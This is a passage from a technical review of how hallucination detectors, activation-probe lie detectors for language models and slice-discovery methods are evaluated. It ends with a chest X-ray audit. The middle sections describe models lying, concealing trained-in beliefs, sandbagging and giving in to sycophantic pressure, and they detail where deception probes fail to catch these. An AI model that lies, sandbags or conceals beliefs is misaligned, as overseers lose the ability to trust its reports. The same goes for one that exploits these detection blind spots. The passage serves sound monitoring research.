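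The team also tried telling the models that they could say "I don't know". Persistent errors then fell from 36% of all errors to 4%, and most of the rest became admissions of uncertainty. The detectors now missed half of the remaining persistent errors, although individual detectors differed widely. The detectors gave their highest scores to the admissions of uncertainty. A test that counts "I don't know" as a hallucination can therefore make a detector look good for flagging answers in which the model has already said it doesn't know.

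### Consistent answers are still usually right

Repeated errors are common even in much stronger models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 800 financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options or translating it, and measured how consistent the answers were:

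| Answers | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Of the wrong answers, 60% were consistent, compared with 90% of all answers. An inconsistent answer was nearly six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one, and keeping only the consistent answers cuts the error rate by a third. This kind of filter is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but it doesn't guarantee that the others are right.

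A second model could help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe on a second model improved detection of repeated errors in nearly every test. The two newer models' errors overlapped much more, with both models wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been unrelated. That baseline implies each model got about 10% of the items wrong, so roughly two thirds of one model's errors were on items the other also got wrong. Some overlap is expected, because exam questions that are hard for one model are probably hard for another, but checking one of these models against the other would miss many errors.

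### Matching detectors to the causes of errors

Whether an error repeats is a symptom, and several causes can produce it. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, distinguish four:

- The model lacks the fact.
- It has learned something false.
- It knows the fact, but a misleading word in the question draws it towards another answer.
- Its reasoning is unstable and can end in different places.

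They expect sampling to work best on errors caused by unstable reasoning or missing facts, and outside evidence on errors caused by false beliefs. For errors caused by misleading words, they built a detector that removes the most influential keyword from the question and measures how the model's preference between two candidate answers changes.

Some of their results fit. On questions about scientists where the model had shown it knew the facts, misleading words caused 57% of the errors. The keyword detector scored 0.91 there, compared with 0.59 for *SelfCheckGPT* and 0.52 for semantic entropy. The keyword detector had an advantage, though, because it was trained on labelled errors, while the other two methods need no training.

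On other benchmarks, the keyword detector did not score higher where misleading words caused more of the errors. Misleading words caused only 11% of the errors on TriviaQA, where the detector had its best score, 0.95. They caused 47% on the maths problems of GSM8K, where it had its worst score, 0.75. Tong and colleagues suggest that errors in maths spread over many steps, so removing one word has less effect. They also assigned the causes after the fact, with different rules for each benchmark. Comparing detectors on each cause within a single benchmark would be a better test, because benchmarks differ in many other ways.

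A detector can also be excellent at finding errors but unable to predict which ones will make the final answer wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) inserted a wrong result into an early step of an arithmetic problem and let small Qwen and Llama models continue. Probes distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from their training data. But among the altered problems alone, the same probes scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting whether the inserted error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one.

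The near-chance scores are rough because, in their standard mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems. Few answers could change from right to wrong, and the comparison group included many problems that the models failed with or without the inserted error. Even so, the probes raised an alarm on 96% to 100% of the altered problems, so an alarm gave almost no information about which final answers the error would make wrong.

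## Deception detectors, split by kind of deception

A false answer can be an honest mistake, like most of those in the previous section, or a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition, under which a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. Its belief is whatever it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Researchers have built probes to detect lies from a model's internal activations, but a probe can be nearly perfect on the kind of lie used to train it and worse than guessing on another.

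### How researchers train a deception probe

Each layer of a language model turns every word it processes into a list of thousands of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of activations averaged over a response, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training fits the weights w and bias b to responses labelled honest or deceptive. The weights define a direction in activation space, and responses whose activations lie further along it get higher scores.

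*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction pairs from which most deception probes learn. The researchers insert the same simple statement, such as one about blue whales, as the model's reply to two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the reply. The researchers ignore the end of the statement so that the probe can't rely on whether it turns out to be true.

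Researchers use artificial examples like these because real ones are hard to get. Labelling a lie requires knowing what the model believes, and models seldom lie about simple facts unless instructed to. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) put social pressure on a small Qwen model, and it gave in on only one of 27 questions it could answer.

The drawback is that all the training examples come from a few prompts. With a few hundred examples and thousands of weights, many directions separate the two classes perfectly. Some may track lying, but others may track a shortcut, such as role-playing or a phrase in the instruction.

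### A direction that does not carry over

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B. They tested it on two insider-trading settings, Confirm and Report, and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each target setting scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two classes, but the direction the role-play probe learned didn't use it well.

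A probe trained and tested in one setting might rely on a quirk of that setting, so a high score doesn't prove that it detects deception. Yoo and Skapars also looked for a signal that the settings share. They described the activations by 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and searched for a small set that carried over to other settings. They still trained the probe's weights on role-play data alone. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on Report with about 15 components and to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. The activations already contained useful features, as with last-layer retraining on the bird photographs.

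But the search used labelled answers from the target setting, so it could have kept components that happened to work only there. In a stricter test, a language model looked at examples from the role-play data and picked 19 components that seemed likely to generalise. The AUROC rose to 0.881 on Report but reached only 0.662 on sandbagging. Both tests used one small model and one source of training data.

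### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues built the benchmark Liars' Bench (2025) to test detectors on several kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. The lies are sorted by the model's reason for lying and by what the misrepresented belief is about, such as the world or the model itself.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of the datasets to test probes on a Mistral model. The ordinary probe reads the activations of the response. The follow-up probe reads the activations after the researchers have asked whether the response was deceptive and filled in "No". These are the AUROCs at a layer two thirds of the way through the network:

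| What the model lies about | Ordinary probe, trained elsewhere | Follow-up probe, trained elsewhere | Follow-up probe, trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| A fact, in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a fact, in a harmful context | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

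In the last row, both probes trained on other data rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies nearly 90% of the time, so they were relying on misleading evidence, like the networks tested on HANS. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication.

A simpler explanation is the wording of the answers. In the Llama-3.3-70B version of this dataset, Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of the 139 lies denied knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers did. A program that just checked whether an answer denied knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.916. Any direction that responds to such wording could therefore get a very high or very low score without detecting lies. This also makes the 0.95 in the table less impressive.

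To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues split the group again, keeping only responses that used the same single sentence to deny knowledge. Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. An instruction-pair probe that had scored 0.936 on the whole dataset scored 0.779 on these responses, and a direction designed to track whether the model knows an answer scored 0.793. Random directions are a better baseline than 0.50, because 2.5% of them scored above 0.733. Both probes beat 0.733, but not by much, and the lies and honest denials were answers to different questions, which may account for some of the remaining signal.

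Across the Llama datasets, probes averaged 0.983 on the kind of data they were trained on and 0.732 on other kinds. Six of the 30 transfer scores were below chance.

### Where probes do transfer

Other tests have found much better transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. Nyoma trained a probe on lies about geography, and it scored 1.00 on science and history. A probe trained on English lies also scored 1.00 in four other languages. But the subject tests had only 12 facts each. Every lie also came from the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were plain questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template, as Nyoma acknowledges.

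The best evidence for transfer comes from tests with many different prompts. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on 31 models, using 64 prompts they wrote to induce lying, through pressure, role-play and direct instructions, and 64 to induce honesty. An instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of about 85%, and detectors generally did better on more capable models. Al Zami and colleagues tested a similar probe on Llama's answers to prompts left out of the probe's training and measured an AUROC of 0.971.

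Most of these tests vary the subject or the wording of the prompt. Probes transfer worse when the reason for lying changes. Ying and colleagues' probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Some of these may not be lies, since a model could take an expert's opinion as evidence that its own answer was wrong. The probes also scored about 0.55 on a set where the user expected falsehoods and the researchers counted true statements as lies, a definition that many readers would dispute.

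*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) suggests that probes fail on sycophancy because they also learn features specific to their training task. When its probes used only the part of the activations that lying and sycophancy share, transfer reached 0.83 on a small Gemma model.

Cooney and colleagues found a large drop on models trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. These are medians:

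| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The instruction-pair probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but few of the lies cleared the threshold, which the team had set to flag 1% of ordinary responses. Al Zami and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on denials of knowledge, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold of this kind.

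The rest of the drop could have come from the training or from the behaviour it produced. To find out, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models a prompt that asked for the same secrecy about gender. The instruction-pair probe did badly on these models too, so the behaviour alone was enough to make it fail. The "Did you lie?" probe, which reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question, kept a balanced accuracy of 85%, so its drop was probably due to the training.

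Wrong labels may also cause low scores. A model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any conflicting belief, and then there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of such models from earlier work and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They built new models that show the belief openly in their written reasoning. This gave an advantage to a detector that reads the reasoning, and that detector scored 82%.

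### One universal probe or several matched ones

If no probe works on every kind of deception, a developer could train one for each kind. Natarajan and colleagues first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to see which choices mattered. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception from a taxonomy published in 1991, including white lies, exaggeration, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Using the best of the 16 kinds for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the standard instructions.

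The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound on what choosing among these 16 probes could achieve, because the researchers ran every probe on each dataset and reported whichever scored highest on that same data. A developer monitoring a real system would have to choose a probe without seeing the correct labels.

Choosing the best probe after seeing the results also inflates its score, because part of its lead may be luck. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, so an AUROC of 0.70 on it has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors of that size, the best score would exceed the probe's true AUROC by about 0.13 on average. The real inflation must be smaller, because the probes' scores are correlated and most of the datasets are larger. One dataset, which tests lies about known facts under pressure, accounts for 30% of the total gain, with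 its AUROC rising from 0.374 to 0.697.

Luck doesn't explain everything, though. The probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The team also generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so that the right probe was known in advance. The matched probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked among the top three probes on eight sets, compared with about three sets by chance. Matching therefore helps when the kind of deception is known, but less reliably than one would expect from the 0.108 figure.

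### When pooling rewards recognising the prompt

A test set that mixes several prompts can make a detector look better than it is, for the same reason that pooling two hospital wards did. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Confidently Deceptive*. They asked each model to report how firmly it could defend its answer, which needs no probe, and treated low commitment as a sign of deception. A second AI model labelled the responses as deceptive or not.

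Three of the five prompts asked for a false answer. For Qwen3-32B on DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting motives, the signal had an AUROC of 0.793 over all five prompts, but 0.732 on the two that didn't ask for one.

The prompt alone partly predicts whether a response is deceptive. The monitor flagged 47% of responses to each of the first two prompts as deceptive, and 98%, 90% and 91% of responses to the other three, which asked for a falsehood. Suppose a program ignores the response and only checks whether the prompt asked for a falsehood. If each prompt supplies the same number of responses, 75% of the deceptive responses come from the falsehood prompts and 83% of the non-deceptive ones come from the other two. The program's AUROC is the average of these, 0.79. This matches the pooled score of the real signal, even though the program can't distinguish between two responses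 to the same prompt.

Pooling can also lower the score. On another benchmark, MASK, the same signal's score fell from 0.723 to 0.644. About 30% of the MASK responses to falsehood prompts were not deceptive by the monitor's standard. If the model reported low commitment to those as well, they would have counted as false alarms.

Asking the model how likely its answer was to be true worked better than asking how firmly it could defend that answer. On DeceptionBench, low reported belief scored 0.884 on the first two prompts and 0.905 over all five. But some models that other researchers had trained to give false answers reported high belief in those answers. For one of them, low reported belief was no better than chance as a signal of deception.

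### Can a list of known kinds cover an unknown one?

Training a probe on more kinds of lie can help it detect a new kind. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, its average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one. Leaving out the denials of knowledge raised the average to 0.915, which means that much of the remaining weakness was on these lies, the kind least like the others. But variety alone isn't enough. When Moustafa and colleagues mixed fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from a single source, the mixture was not the best training set for any of their four tests.

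Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their kinds of deception at once did well on every kind, including the two on which the other probes had failed. One direction can therefore cover all the kinds on their list, but it may not work on others.

They could also predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from the similarity of two probes, one trained elsewhere (A) and one trained on the target kind (B):

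similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance of the target activations, so the similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. Probe B is nearly perfect on that data, so a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's must also do well. Calculating the similarity requires labelled examples of the target kind of deception, which nobody has for an unknown kind.

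Running many matched probes at once also increases false positives. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest answers and their errors are independent, together they will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of honest answers. Correlated errors would reduce that figure, but the developer would still need stricter thresholds to offset the increase, and each probe would then catch fewer lies.

Competitions with hidden test sets come closer to measuring performance on an unknown kind of deception. Al Zami and colleagues scored their detectors on eight datasets from one such contest after finalizing their methods. Their main detector had matched or beaten an ordinary instruction-pair probe on average on Liars' Bench, but on the contest datasets it scored 0.657 and the ordinary probe scored 0.784. The detectors' results on known kinds of deception were a poor predictor of which would do better on new ones.

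Even a hidden test set can include only lies that someone has verified. To label a response as a lie, researchers must first establish what the model believes, which Cooney and colleagues point out is itself a form of lie detection. A lie that no current method can reveal would be left out of the test set or labeled "honest". Cooney and colleagues think detectors may still be useful as one part of a wider audit, but that current ones can't support a claim such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

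## Searching for failing groups that nobody has labelled

Stratifying by known kinds of deception misses the kinds that nobody has thought of, and stratifying by any other variable has the same limit. Slice discovery automates the search for failing groups that Oakden-Rayner did by eye. It takes a trained classifier and a set of test cases and returns groups on which the classifier does badly.

A program can trivially find a group with a high error rate by returning all the errors. A useful group must also be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person can recognise, such as a missing chest drain. Most methods therefore look for errors that resemble each other. But if the errors helped to define a group, its high error rate is weak evidence that the classifier fails on that kind of case.

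### How Domino works

Many later methods use Domino as their yardstick. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe three steps.

1. **Embed.** A pretrained network turns each example into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar examples get similar numbers. For photographs the team used CLIP, which learned from images and their captions and places both in the same space. A photograph of a dog on a beach therefore lands near the words "dog on a beach". For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, they used networks trained on medical data and the matching reports.
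2. **Slice.** A mixture model, which assumes that the data come from several overlapping clusters, sorts the examples into groups. It uses each example's embedding, its true label and the classifier's prediction.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the closest match from thousands of candidate phrases. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of waterbirds would probably just be "waterbird".

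The second step is where the errors come in. If example i has embedding z_i, true label y_i and predicted label ŷ_i, and S_j is group j, the model maximises

sum over i of log [ sum over j of P(S_j) × P(z_i | S_j) × P(y_i | S_j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ ]

Each group has its own multidimensional bell curve of embeddings and its own frequencies of labels and of predictions. The setting γ controls how much the labels and predictions affect the grouping. If γ is 0, the program groups examples by appearance alone. If γ is very large, appearance hardly matters, and the groups are just the false positives, the false negatives and the two kinds of correct answer. At values in between, the program can find a group such as missed pneumothoraces that look alike.

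### A benchmark of planted failures

To measure how often this works, the team needed failing groups whose members they already knew. They built 1,235 test settings from celebrity portraits, everyday photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, and planted three kinds of failure:

- Rare groups, which made up between 1% and 10% of their class in the training data.
- Correlation groups, where the label went together with some other attribute that the classifier could use as a shortcut.
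- Noisy groups, where between 1% and 30% of the labels were wrong.

A trained classifier qualified only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted group. But it might also have other weaknesses, and a program that found one of those would get no credit, so the team also simulated classifiers whose remaining errors were scattered at random.

The main score, precision-at-10, takes the ten examples that the program assigns most confidently to a group and counts how many belong to the planted one. Domino recovered 36% of the planted groups, and earlier methods recovered at most 23%. On photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the planted group's name or a synonym of it in 35% of rare groups, 41% of correlation groups and 39% of noisy ones.

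With trained classifiers on photographs, CLIP's embeddings beat the classifier's own internal features by nearly 15 points of precision. A network trained on images alone did as well as CLIP, so the gain came from using a separate network, not from CLIP's training on text. The classifier's own features were much more competitive on correlation groups, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut has to represent it. This fits the earlier clustering of X-rays, which found chest drains but not metal implants.

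A baseline that only sorts examples by true and predicted label beat Domino's mixture model on correlation groups in photographs. The baseline probably works because a strong shortcut accounts for most errors of one type. In Waterbirds, for instance, most waterbirds that a network classifies as landbirds are on land, so anyone who looks at those errors will soon notice the background.

Newer methods are often compared with GEORGE and Domino, both described in *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). GEORGE reduces the classifier's own features to two dimensions and clusters the examples within each class. When Eyuboglu and colleagues gave GEORGE the same CLIP embeddings as Domino, its precision on rare and noisy groups of photographs was about half of Domino's 0.64.

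Spotlight searches the embedding space for dense regions where the classifier's loss is high. It inspired Domino's use of labels and predictions. High loss alone doesn't distinguish one type of failure from another, which may be why Spotlight has scored poorly in later tests.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Precision-at-10 covers only ten examples per group, and a real user has no planted group to compare them with. The user looks at some pictures and decides what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether users' conclusions were true.

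Researchers trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs. For each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they produced 12 groups of photographs. Four came from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and four were random samples of the network's misses. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of the 60 groups without knowing where they came from. For each group, a student looked at the top 20 photographs and described the kind of picture on which the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three students saw each group, giving 180 descriptions.

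The researchers then searched for other photographs that matched each description. They ranked the photographs of that object by their CLIP similarity to the description, and labelled up to 40 matches by hand. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on the matches was at least 20 points lower than on typical photographs of the object. For 136 descriptions they found at least 15 matches, enough to run the test:

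| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random misses. Its lead is encouraging, but more than a quarter of the descriptions it prompted were still wrong. The verdicts on individual descriptions are also imprecise, because an accuracy figure based on 15 photographs has a standard error of about 12 points. Some descriptions will have landed on the wrong side of the 20-point threshold by chance. The matches were also the photographs most similar to the description, which may not be typical of everything it covers.

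How well a description fitted the pictures was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot together, the correlation between the number of matching pictures and correctness was 0.06. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions.

Suppose, for example, that a network recognises 80% of all giraffes and also 80% of giraffes standing behind trees. It would miss 40 of 200 photographs of giraffes behind trees, and a program that looks for similar errors could return 20 of those 40. Every picture in that group would show a giraffe behind trees that the network had missed, but the network would be no worse at recognising giraffes behind trees than at recognising other giraffes.

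The students also often disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot produced, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use this disagreement to collect several hypotheses about a group and test each one.

### Checking a description against the whole dataset

In the giraffe example, finding all 200 photographs would reveal the error. Finding them by hand is slow, and searching for keywords works badly. In a set of hotel reviews, for example, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location. Searching for a longer list of words and phrases, written after reading 30% of the relevant reviews, found 65%.

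*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes semantic data slicing, in which the user types a word or phrase and a language model decides whether each example in the dataset fits it. In the best fully automatic version, GPT-4 labels eight examples, and a smaller, cheaper model uses them as a guide to label the rest. Labelling 6,000 online comments took about 15 minutes and cost roughly $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

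The team tested the method on 26 groups in four text datasets where the members were already known. Its labels had an average F1 of 72%, ranging from 30% for comments mentioning men to 97% for book reviews. F1 is a score that falls both when the labels include wrong examples and when they miss right ones. Despite their errors, the labels were good enough for comparing classifier accuracy. The method found all seven groups with significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole, with one false alarm.

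As with the mutations, imperfect group labels often make a gap look smaller. A toxicity classifier was 93.5% accurate overall but 75.0% accurate on comments that people had labelled as mentioning Black people. When the language model labelled the comments instead, accuracy on this group was 79.0%. Labelling errors can also create a gap, as they did in the false alarm. In a test set for hate-speech detection, accuracy on examples about gay people was 70.6%, slightly above average, but it was 63.8% on the examples that the language model selected for this group.

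The human labels weren't always right either. The researchers checked 40 comments that the language model had apparently put in a group by mistake, and judged that 24 did belong there.

Semantic data slicing tests a hypothesis but doesn't supply one, so it complements slice discovery. However, the 26 groups had short, clear names, and descriptions that people write while looking at a grid of pictures may be harder to apply. In a small case study, Yang and colleagues labelled a researcher's texts by whether they related to gender. The researcher saw that many of the selected texts merely contained a gendered pronoun, and realised that the topic of interest was imbalances of power.

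### What newer methods change

Domino encourages coherence only indirectly, through clustering. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure coherence directly and without any labels for the groups. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. The compactness of a group S is then

compactness = (number of links between members of S) / (number of members of S)

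so it is high when the members are mostly each other's neighbours. Their method gives every example i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

sum over i of w_i × loss_i + λ × sum over i and j of w_i × w_j × q_ij

where q_ij is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much coherence counts. A cap on the total weight limits the size of the group. Because the method needs only a loss for each example, it also works for tasks other than classification, such as locating pedestrians in street scenes.

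On 886 planted failures from the public version of Domino's benchmark, precision-at-10 was as follows:

| Planted failure | Spotlight | PlaneSpot | Domino | Compactness method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 32% | 26% | 36% | 47% |
| Rare | 29% | 18% | 53% | 61% |
| Noisy labels | 43% | 29% | 52% | 61% |

The new method also had the highest compactness, but it was the only one of the four that maximised compactness, so precision-at-10 is the fairer comparison.

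On CelebA, the method found a known problem without any labels for it. A network that recognises blond hair was right for 76% of blond people overall but only 34% of the group the method returned, and the sampled pictures from that group all showed men. Among people without blond hair, the method returned a group of women in vintage-looking photographs, where accuracy was 76% compared with 98% overall. Nobody had planted that group, so this finding needs checking against all the vintage photographs.

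*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) works in the opposite order, describing the images before searching for failing groups. A language model that can process images proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the picture as a whole, such as an animal's colour or the sharpness of the image, and then tags every image. The program goes through combinations of tags and reports those on which the classifier has poor accuracy. A group such as "white teddy bears that are not holding anything" is therefore coherent and already has a description, and it includes the matching images that the classifier gets right.

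Checking every combination of tags is slow because there are so many. Adding a tag can't make a group larger, so once a group has fewer than ten images, the program can skip every narrower version of it. This and similar shortcuts made the search up to 510 times faster than checking every combination.

HiBug2 reported 1,086 failing groups for a network that distinguishes types of bear. It defined a failing group as a combination of three tags with accuracy at least 20 points below average. That count is a poor measure of how many distinct problems the network has, because many of the groups overlap and small groups can fall that far below average by luck. If a classifier were 78% accurate on every kind of image, about one in 20 groups of ten images would do so.

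A repair experiment gives stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues added 500 training images chosen to match the worst groups, and the network's accuracy on separate test images rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%. The groups therefore contained useful information about the network's weaknesses, even if some of them were noise.

CB-SLICE requires the classifier to be a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of recognisable concepts and then predicts the class from those alone. A bird classifier might predict the size of the bird and the colour of its wings before predicting "waterbird". CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers and clusters the misclassified examples by the classifier's predictions for those concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that contributed most to forming it, so the explanation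 comes from the classifier's own intermediate predictions rather than from a separate program.

Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with known failing groups. These are the precision-at-10 scores when the classifier learned the concepts first and the classes second:

| Dataset | Spotlight | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
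| CelebA | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE had a large advantage in this test because its concept labels included the attributes that define the failing groups, such as the background in Waterbirds and hair colour in CelebA. The test therefore shows that CB-SLICE can pick out the right attributes from a list, which is easier than finding a failure that nobody has labelled. If the list lacks the attribute that defines a failing group, the method may well miss that group.

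CB-SLICE found some finer groups that were not in the answer key. About 80% of landbirds on water were classified correctly, so the background alone didn't explain the errors. In one cluster, the classifier had also misclassified landbirds as medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. Size and background together pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer. But CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified examples, so accuracy within any of its groups is 0% by construction. Someone still has to measure accuracy on all the landbirds that match the description.

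### Fifteen groups in 22,281 chest X-rays

Benchmarks with planted failures don't show whether slice discovery adds much in practice. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried it on CheXpertPlus, a set of chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. The network they trained to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) had an accuracy of 0.87 and an AUROC of 0.86 on 22,281 test images.

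The researchers used a simplified version of Domino that grouped the X-rays by their CLIP embeddings and the network's predicted probabilities. It ignored the true labels so that a hospital could also use it to sort new patients. They set the number of groups at 15 in advance, fitted the groups on 22,263 other images, then assigned the test images to them. Fitting and testing on separate images is good practice because a chance run of errors in the first set is unlikely to recur in the second.

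Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex, race and the direction of the X-ray beam. The team concluded that slice discovery exposes larger gaps than the usual audit.

The low end of that range comes from a single group, A5:

| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
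| All test images | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| A5 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

With a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, the network classified nearly every image in A5 as positive, so its accuracy there is roughly the share of those images that show an enlarged heart.

We could ignore the pictures and sort the X-rays only by the network's answer. From the overall figures, we estimate that about 15% of the test images show an enlarged heart, so about 58% of the network's positive answers and about 91% of its negative answers are right. The accuracies of these two crude groups would span nearly the whole range from 0.61 to 0.92, but we would learn nothing about which patients the network fails on.

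Bissoto and colleagues point out that the share of sick patients in a group affects accuracy but not AUROC, and A5's AUROC is also low. However, selecting images by their score also lowers AUROC. Suppose the network's scores for enlarged and normal hearts follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier calculation for mutations. An AUROC of 0.86 then means the centres are 1.53 standard deviations apart. A threshold with a specificity of 0.94 has a sensitivity of 0.49, close to the actual 0.47. If we keep only the images above that threshold, a randomly chosen enlarged heart outscores a randomly chosen normal one only 69% of the time.

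So a network that was equally good on every kind of patient would have an AUROC of about 0.69 among the images it classified as positive. This is enough to explain A5's AUROC of 0.67 ± 0.03, which is another case of circular stratification. A5 was also the only one of the 15 groups whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images.

Two further results support this reading. The researchers found no recorded attribute that explained A5. They also repeated the search with embeddings from a network trained on biomedical images. Most of the groups changed, but one again consisted almost entirely of positive predictions, with the same accuracy (0.61) and AUROC (0.67).

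Groups A9 and A10 also stood out for their high scores. Without A5, A9 and A10, accuracy in the discovered groups runs from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than for the recorded attributes.

A5 could still be useful as a warning to doctors that about four in ten positive answers in this group are wrong, since a hospital knows the network's score for each new patient. But an ordinary report of how often positive answers are right would provide much the same warning.

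Some of the other groups may reflect real weaknesses in the network. In A0, which the researchers describe as men with a high body mass index, it detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The researchers suggest that doctors could assess such patients by hand, but there is reason to check first whether sex and weight explain the low rate. The network detected 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 47% in morbidly obese patients, both about average. The combination could still be a problem, but so could something else that the patients in A0 share. The estimate for A0 is also uncertain by 10 percentage points either way.

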